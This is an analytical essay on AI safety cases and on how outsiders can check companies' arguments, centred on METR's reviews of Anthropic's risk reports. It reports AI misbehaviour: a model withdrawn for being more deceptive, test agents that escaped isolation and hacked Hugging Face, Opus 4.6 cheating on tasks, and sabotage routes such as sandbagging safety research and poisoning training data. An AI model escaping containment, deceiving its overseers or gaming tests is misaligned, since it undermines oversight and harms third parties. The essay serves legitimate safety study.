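Researchers have known for some years that debate can fail because of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find without an impractical amount of computing. In earlier versions of debate, a debater who couldn't identify the flaw in an opponent's argument would lose, so a dishonest debater could use an obfuscated argument to force a draw.

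The same problem could affect a safety case that people wrote and reviewed. Okafor could trace most of her 60 points of doubt about the ten-premise case to one premise. If the argument had 1,000 steps, she could spread those 60 points evenly and be 99.94% sure of every step. She could then consistently think the conclusion was probably false without having any particular step to investigate. An argument this long would lose much of its advantage over a bare claim, even with every step written down.

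Buhl and her colleagues hope to avoid the problem with a new form of debate. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability, so the estimator doesn't have to point to the flaw. The rewards are meant to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy, but Buhl and her colleagues still list whether they do as an open question.

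The new form of debate also assumes stability, which means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer. This matters because training will never be perfect, so the probabilities will always be slightly off. A long argument would be unstable if, for example, it came out as true when one of its claims was 51% likely and as false when that claim was 49% likely. The prover and estimator could hardly get that right every time. Buhl and her colleagues aren't sure how to show that important questions are stable, so they leave that box blank too. If a question isn't stable, the system should give no answer, which would be safe but not very useful.

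To support the third claim, the company would keep judging and retraining the system while using it. The fourth claim needs a limit on how much damage a few mistakes can do. If the system has a 1% error rate and takes 1,000 actions in one project, we would expect about ten mistakes. Ten may be acceptable if sabotage would take 50 bad actions, but not if it would take one. The average could also be misleading, since a system that was right in 99 projects and wrong throughout the hundredth would have the same 1% error rate. So the company would have to retrain the system often enough to catch such a change early.

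Experiments on debate don't yet fill these gaps. Debate has helped judges in some studies where the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far not in studies where both had the same or nearly the same information. Buhl and her colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they identify which of its claims still have no support.

### The York critique

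Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York, think that people who write AI safety cases have borrowed the name from safety engineering without enough of the method. They criticise the template about hacking for having no argument between a claim and its evidence. They give the claim as "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", and the evidence is monitoring and plans for responding if someone discovers a new kind of attack.

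The missing argument would have to be something like "We will notice any new kind of attack and withdraw the model before it does unacceptable harm." Written down, this is easy to criticise. An attack could do its damage before anyone noticed, the developer would lose money by withdrawing the model, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Goemans and colleagues mention all three problems. But even perfect monitoring would show only that the developer could limit the damage from a novel attack, not that there was "no risk" of one. The York complaint is more than a quibble about boxes in a diagram, because a written argument would have exposed this mismatch.

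Their other main criticism is that AI safety cases justify a finished model instead of guiding its development. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the decision to deploy a system, though they say their framework could also apply to training decisions. A developer that starts its safety case after training may end up with what Kelly called an apologetic safety case, in which it looks for reasons why a problem doesn't matter.

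Feakins and colleagues find more about development in *Safety cases: A scalable approach to frontier AI safety*, a 2025 paper by Hilton and colleagues at AISI, but say that it gives little detail. They object to its idea of a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They also read it as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest instead that a careful organisation matters more as systems become more powerful and harder to understand.

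Feakins and colleagues are right that a developer should start early, but the comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers can specify what an engine should do before they build it, whereas Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's abilities after training it. Developers therefore have to rely more on testing. In Feakins and colleagues' example, a developer can't remove all dangerous knowledge about weapons from the training data, so it uses human feedback and then a further training method to make the model refuse harmful requests. The developer would still need tests to show that these measures worked, and would have to assume that the model behaves the same way in use. The criticism applies less to the debate case, which starts from how the developer trains the system.

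The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, which shares an author with the York critique, is more constructive. Habli and colleagues put the argument about an AI model inside a larger one about the system that contains it, the people who use it, and conflicts between safety and other values such as privacy. One of their examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors know that drugs that raise blood pressure are dangerous for patients whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers can therefore penalise the model during training for recommending them to such patients, and the safety case can connect the medical claim with the technical one.

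Knowing where a system will be used makes it easier to list the dangers and choose realistic tests, but this helps much less with a general-purpose model, which anyone can use for almost anything. For such models, Habli and colleagues rely particularly on tests, independent audits and attempts to break the safeguards, so their argument needs the same premises about whether testers can draw out a model's abilities and whether the model can recognise tests.

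Another response is to state how confident we are in each premise. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats every claim as either true or false, and suggest adding probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) applied the Assurance 2.0 method to an inability argument about cyberattacks and found confidence difficult to quantify, though trying to do so could improve the case. If a developer has no evidence that its list of dangers is complete, assigning that claim a 90% probability doesn't provide any.

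### Long's objection

The York researchers want AI developers to use more methods from safety engineering. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a PhD student in the same research community, doubts that this will be enough. He argues that anyone who applies these methods to a highly capable AI system immediately faces unsolved scientific problems. He thinks these problems belong to agent foundations, a field that tries to explain in general terms what it means for something to pursue goals and reason about the world.

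Long describes how safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. They usually put everything the designer controls inside it and treat the rest as the environment. If the boundary is too small, the designer will overlook some risks, and if it is too large, the designer becomes responsible for risks they can't control. The engineers then specify the conditions in which the system must be safe, usually considering its intended use but not deliberate attacks.

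This is fairly straightforward for an infusion pump on a hospital ward. It is harder for an AI agent that can write its own software, instruct other agents and save notes that affect what it does next week. Solicitors Journal argues that, for companies using such agents, the agent consists of the model plus its instructions, memory, tools and access rights, and that changing any of these can change the risk. Lee and colleagues add that a company may build its product on a model that another company controls and can change. If people can ask the agent to do anything they can describe, it is also hard to say which conditions it was designed for.

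*Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* raises a related doubt about whether anyone can give strong assurances about a system that wasn't designed to be formally verifiable, or do so in time for advanced AI.

Engineers can make some progress without waiting for this science. Nobody needed a theory of agency to see that the hacking template lacked an argument about novel attacks, and nobody needs one to argue that a model that can barely write a working program can't hack into a power grid. Developers could also pay for better studies of how people perform with and without a model. Long's objection is much stronger for a model that has dangerous abilities, because its developer must argue about what the model will do in situations that nobody has tested. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to run into difficulty with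 frontier AI. Until researchers solve some of these problems, a developer could limit the model to uses narrow enough to test. If it releases the model for general use instead, it will be relying on premises it can only assert.

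## Have AI companies published arguments that outsiders can check?

Anthropic has come closest to publishing arguments that outsiders can check. From October 2025 to August 2026, it published at least four long reports arguing that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. It let METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, review two of the reports and part of a third. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had started using safety cases, but did not give the arguments themselves in the announcement. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of whether a model could scheme undetected, and explained how low scores could support an inability argument. The researchers included results for real models but focused mainly on the method.

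### Five questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

In late September 2026, OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". According to The Indian Express, it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warns that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI recommends checking the training data, tracking whether models recognise tests, containing the models and monitoring what they do.

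The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines ask for written dissents and for approval by three senior people. He would be glad to see OpenAI do everything on its list, but doubts that this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The infusion pump's manufacturer had the same problem of listing good measures without explaining why they were enough.

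OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases". A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI also explains that it uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. But being told only that a safety case exists gives readers little more to check than being told that the system is safe.

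There is some evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can stop a release. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Approval from a review process is more informative if the process sometimes blocks releases. However, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model, so OpenAI might have cancelled it without any safety process.

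Anthropic's reports contain much more argument. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* describes a report of more than 50 pages on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, for example by quietly weakening safety research or hiding flaws in code. Anthropic also published a wider risk report in February 2026, with a section on whether its models could automate scientific research. The table applies the five questions from the pump case to these documents and to OpenAI's two posts.

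| Question | OpenAI's posts, September and November 2026 | Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim precise? | Hardly. The posts are mostly about general practice | Partly. Anthropic names the model and eight routes to harm, but gives the risk only as "very low but not negligible" | Partly. Anthropic names the most capable model covered, but gives the risk only as "very low" |
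| Is each inference justified? | Partly. OpenAI explains why it uses several layers, but a list of layers doesn't show that they are enough | Mostly, with gaps that METR could point to | No. Anthropic moves from AI research to all research without an argument |
| Are defeaters sought and answered? | Sought. OpenAI wants written dissents and attacks its own containment | Yes. An internal team and METR reviewed the report, and Anthropic revised it | Partly. METR's review led Anthropic to plan a correction, but larger objections remain |
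| Is it stated what would overturn the conclusion? | Partly. A model must pass a review before each new stage | Yes, though METR thinks one condition is missing | Partly. Anthropic promises a fuller report if it becomes less sure of the model's limits |
| Can a reviewer inspect the evidence? | Outsiders have mainly OpenAI's description | Partly. Much of it is public, and METR saw more | Hardly. The public got a summary, and METR got some details |

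Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights two changes. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also revised its rating for one kind of chemical and biological risk, after discovering that a safeguard had had a gap for eleven months. Outsiders could not have learned from Anthropic's earlier argument alone that one of its premises was false. Publishing the correction was still useful, because it showed readers that Anthropic can overlook such a fault for most of a year.

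Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an external review of the August report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Trust had not done so when the August report came out.

### What METR accepted and disputed

Anthropic's first sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, listed nine ways a model acting on its own could help cause a catastrophe. It made three general claims: that the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the report's conclusion and first claim, and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that a model might not need complex reasoning to hide a bad motive, because training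 might have taught it to leave out such motives by habit.

Before relying on Anthropic's claims, METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. This matters because researchers read that reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

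Anthropic's first answer was a bare claim, though there is no sign that anyone meant to mislead METR. Anthropic changed the answer because someone asked what it was based on. Over the whole review, the number of problems on METR's list fell from 23 to 12, partly because Anthropic rewrote its argument.

Anthropic made four general claims in its 2026 report on Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates the reasoning behind each one separately from whether METR agrees with it.

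| Anthropic's claim, in brief | Reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained in Anthropic's usual way are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| Anthropic's tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
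| The model's limits, together with the safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |

METR accepted that the tests found no dangerous goals, but wasn't sure that they would have found such goals if the model had them. METR suspected that the model could tell when a scenario was artificial, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how this affected the results.

METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not tested the two in quite the same way. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but Anthropic's assessment had missed some of the known misbehaviour, so METR thought the assessment might have missed other things too.

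Because Anthropic had written out its argument, METR could identify where this doubt mattered. The argument relied heavily on the tests for three of the eight routes to harm: holding back on safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and influencing government decisions. METR only "mostly" agreed that these three contributed little risk, but it agreed without reservation about the other five. Okafor did much the same when she traced most of her doubt to premise 8.

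METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer could reasonably use that evidence in March, but Anthropic couldn't have used it in February to decide whether to release the model.

Anthropic had also listed the conditions that had to stay true for its conclusion to apply to later models. METR noticed that one condition from the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale, had disappeared. If one did, Claude would have more opportunities to sabotage that developer's research, perhaps under weaker safeguards. The omission would have been hard to spot if Anthropic had written only that its conclusion should hold "for similar models".

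Some of the exchange took place in private. Anthropic told METR that there were methodological problems with an experiment testing whether the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score implied. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

### Sixteen employees

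METR was more critical of the section on automated research. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that the model could not automate AI research, and that the risk of it causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was therefore very low. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests in this area that those tests could no longer show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

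The survey asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought so. But three had first said it was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, then counted them all as saying no. METR (2026) reports in the summary of its original review that one answer was missing and Anthropic had miscounted it as negative. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different".

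The *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which METR updated to allow for Anthropic's planned correction, identifies a more serious problem, which is that the survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 1% or 49%. A heading in the survey about abilities "we don't expect to see" might also have nudged people towards low answers.

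METR also found two gaps in the reasoning. First, Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for research in other dangerous fields, such as biology, but gave no argument that AI research would be automated first. In Toulmin's terms, Anthropic had left out a warrant. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted to see the argument for it. Second, even if AI couldn't do all of the research, it might speed up human researchers enough to cause the same dangers.

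METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". If it had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Its own tests persuaded it, along with the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field. So the conclusion could be true, and a well-informed reviewer could accept it, even though the published argument for it was poor.

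The possibility that AI might speed up research without taking it over soon became important. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its results on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the increase to AI, although people were still in charge of the research. The results show that METR had found a real weakness in the argument six months earlier, but they don't show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6, because they include newer, unreleased models.

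Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its research in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and tests. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the figure as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's estimate six weeks later was higher but consistent with this. Nobody could have compared the two if Anthropic had written only that AI was "helping" its research.

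### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

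The assurance that the test environment would contain the agents turned out to be wrong. OpenAI has since concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

OpenAI probably had no safety case for the July test, because it was still calling safety cases an aspiration two months later. The rules it had published were also mainly about release, although a model that can get out of a test can do harm without being released. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. Only a model with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covered released models, and internal ones only in some cases.

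If OpenAI had argued for the assurance, it might have written something like this:

> 1. The agents have no route from the test environment to the internet.
>
> 2. The agents cannot communicate with each other.
>
> 3. If an agent does get out, we will notice and stop it before it harms anyone.

All three premises turned out to be false, but each suggests something to check beforehand. A reviewer could also have asked how the number of agents affected the argument. If 1,200 agents each have an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70% (1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70). If the second premise is false too, an agent that succeeds can tell all the others.

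Writing the argument down might not have prevented the attack. The Nimrod team wrote down that a fire-suppression system protected the bay, and nobody checked whether it did. OpenAI's engineers might have tested the environment against weaker models and confidently reported that it was secure. Still, the incident supports the complaint Feakins and colleagues had made in March, that AI safety cases concentrate on justifying finished models. Buhl and colleagues had also said in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, not only why it is safe enough to release.

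Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests, and told Congress that this was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, as saying that Anthropic later backed away from this explanation. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real organisations, but Congress would want to know what they would have done if they had known the organisations were real, which it doesn't explain.

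### Should evidence come before arguments?

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it is too early to put much effort into verifying companies' arguments. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on tests.

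Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists. They would think of hypotheses that matter for risk, look for many different ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they could, which she calls evidence transparency. Outsiders would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult questions.

Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies would learn what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate. And the public could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Her example is METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. METR didn't publish its prompts or code, but she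 thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, thinks that writing a safety case would harm researchers' judgement in practice, because it sets them the task of arguing that a model is safe. Leveson has the same worry about confirmation bias, and AI researchers may also have a commercial interest in the answer. Greenblatt also suspects that companies would carry on even if tests designed for a safety case came out badly. He would prefer researchers to look for evidence of danger that other people can understand, and he favours reports on risk over safety cases.

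Joshua Clymer, who sorted AI safety arguments into four kinds, expects nearly the opposite effect on researchers. He thinks most of the value of safety cases will come from clearer thinking. For example, he came across the problem of rare failures by thinking about how to construct a safety case. Even so, he prefers risk reports for the near future, partly because companies would find safety cases too much work.

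Clymer and Greenblatt could both be right, about different people. Clymer both writes the arguments and criticizes them as an outsider, whereas an employee facing a release date might well write what the company hopes to hear. The survey of 16 employees somewhat supports Greenblatt. Anthropic went back to the five people whose answers implied danger, but METR mentions no similar check on the eleven whose answers implied safety. But Anthropic's written argument let METR see how much depended on the survey.

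METR's reviews also suggest a reply to Cotra. In February 2026 METR asked Anthropic to say what abilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably as testable claims. Anthropic's revision in early March was enough for METR to drop the objection. The right evidence about sabotage is hard to collect until someone has said what would count as being capable of it. Cotra's investigators would also have to write down their hypotheses. Once they had drawn a conclusion from the results and answered some objections, they would have much of a safety case (or a case for danger).

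Cotra's point about precision is still strong, because readers can't easily tell what would make "very low but not negligible" false. Even a written threshold may be hard to check. After reading METR's November report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her judgment would be easier to confirm or reject if the company had defined the term with a number.

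### Sealed evidence

The November investigation shows how hard evidence transparency can be. Anthropic gave METR research data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report that wasn't already public, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. According to METR's statement, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said its report therefore fell short of evidence transparency, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

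Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable excuse for secrecy, but the evidence remains harder to check. The secrecy also suits the company, so outsiders would like to know how much of the redacted material was dangerous.

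When a company hides its evidence, a reader can still check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but has to take somebody's word that the premises are true. Taking METR's word is still better than accepting a bare "It is safe" from Anthropic, because METR has less reason to mislead anyone and its staff have seen the data. However, METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same data might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

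An outside reviewer also needs to be independent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it free access to their models. A reviewer who needs a company's permission to do the next review has some reason to stay on good terms with it. METR's criticism of the employee survey suggests that this hasn't made it very reluctant to criticize.

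Anthropic's control over what METR published has varied from review to review.

| METR's review | Anthropic's control over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First sabotage report, October 2025 | Could check the text, on an informal understanding that this was to protect confidential information | No changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Could redact sensitive information or veto the review | METR reworded one minor point |
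| Automated research, May 2026 | Could redact sensitive information or veto the review | No redactions |
| Speed of research, November 2026 | Could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence |

A veto makes a favourable review weaker evidence, even if the company never uses the veto, because readers can't be sure they would have seen an unfavourable one. METR reduced this problem by getting permission to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have drawn their own conclusions if it had never appeared. In future, METR wants to remove the general veto and let companies check only for information that needs redacting.

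Withholding evidence is less of a problem when the conclusion doesn't depend on it. In early 2026, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a pilot assessment of the risk that the companies' internal agents might go rogue. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, no other redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR about this, but that is easier than trusting it about a whole body of unseen evidence.

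### Making the arguments easier to check

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Embedded evaluators could look at evidence while a model is still in training, and could ask for the raw data when a summary seems too tidy. In its 2025 review, METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models, and could interview only one employee about the company's answers. An evaluator who worked there for a year could do much better, though they might come to share their colleagues' assumptions. It matters who can dismiss the evaluators, and whether they can publish a disagreement without the company's consent.

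Readers also depend less on anyone's word when a check is reproducible, meaning that a second person can run it and get the same result. OpenAI recently proposed requiring companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed level of capability. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the scores OpenAI published came from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist also accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies.

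An evaluator could choose a text that no company has seen, run the same public code on every company's model, and publish the scores. The companies wouldn't have to reveal how they built their models. This works for a simple measurement, but we can't yet check the claim "This model has no dangerous goals" this way, because there is no agreed test for it.

Companies could agree on what counts as good evidence. OpenAI says in a policy proposal, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, that international standards can provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, these standards would not automatically require anyone to review a model before release. A company could therefore fail to meet the standards and still release its model.

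Companies mostly decide for themselves how much to show. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has committed it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full external reviews that the public can read. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, and concludes that the arrangement depends on trust.

Governments have begun to ask developers for more. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so even a bare claim about it should carry a little more weight. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a safety case. Developers who sign it must justify in detail why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that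 justification would no longer hold. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May partly to explain how it would meet these two sets of rules.

The code requires developers to give the justification to the EU's AI Office, but they don't have to publish all of it, so the public may see only a summary, or nothing. The public would gain most from seeing the list of conditions, which a company could often publish without revealing secrets. For example, METR wanted Anthropic to restore the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale. If a rival announced that it had given Claude to all its engineers, outsiders could tell that this condition no longer held without access to Anthropic's data.
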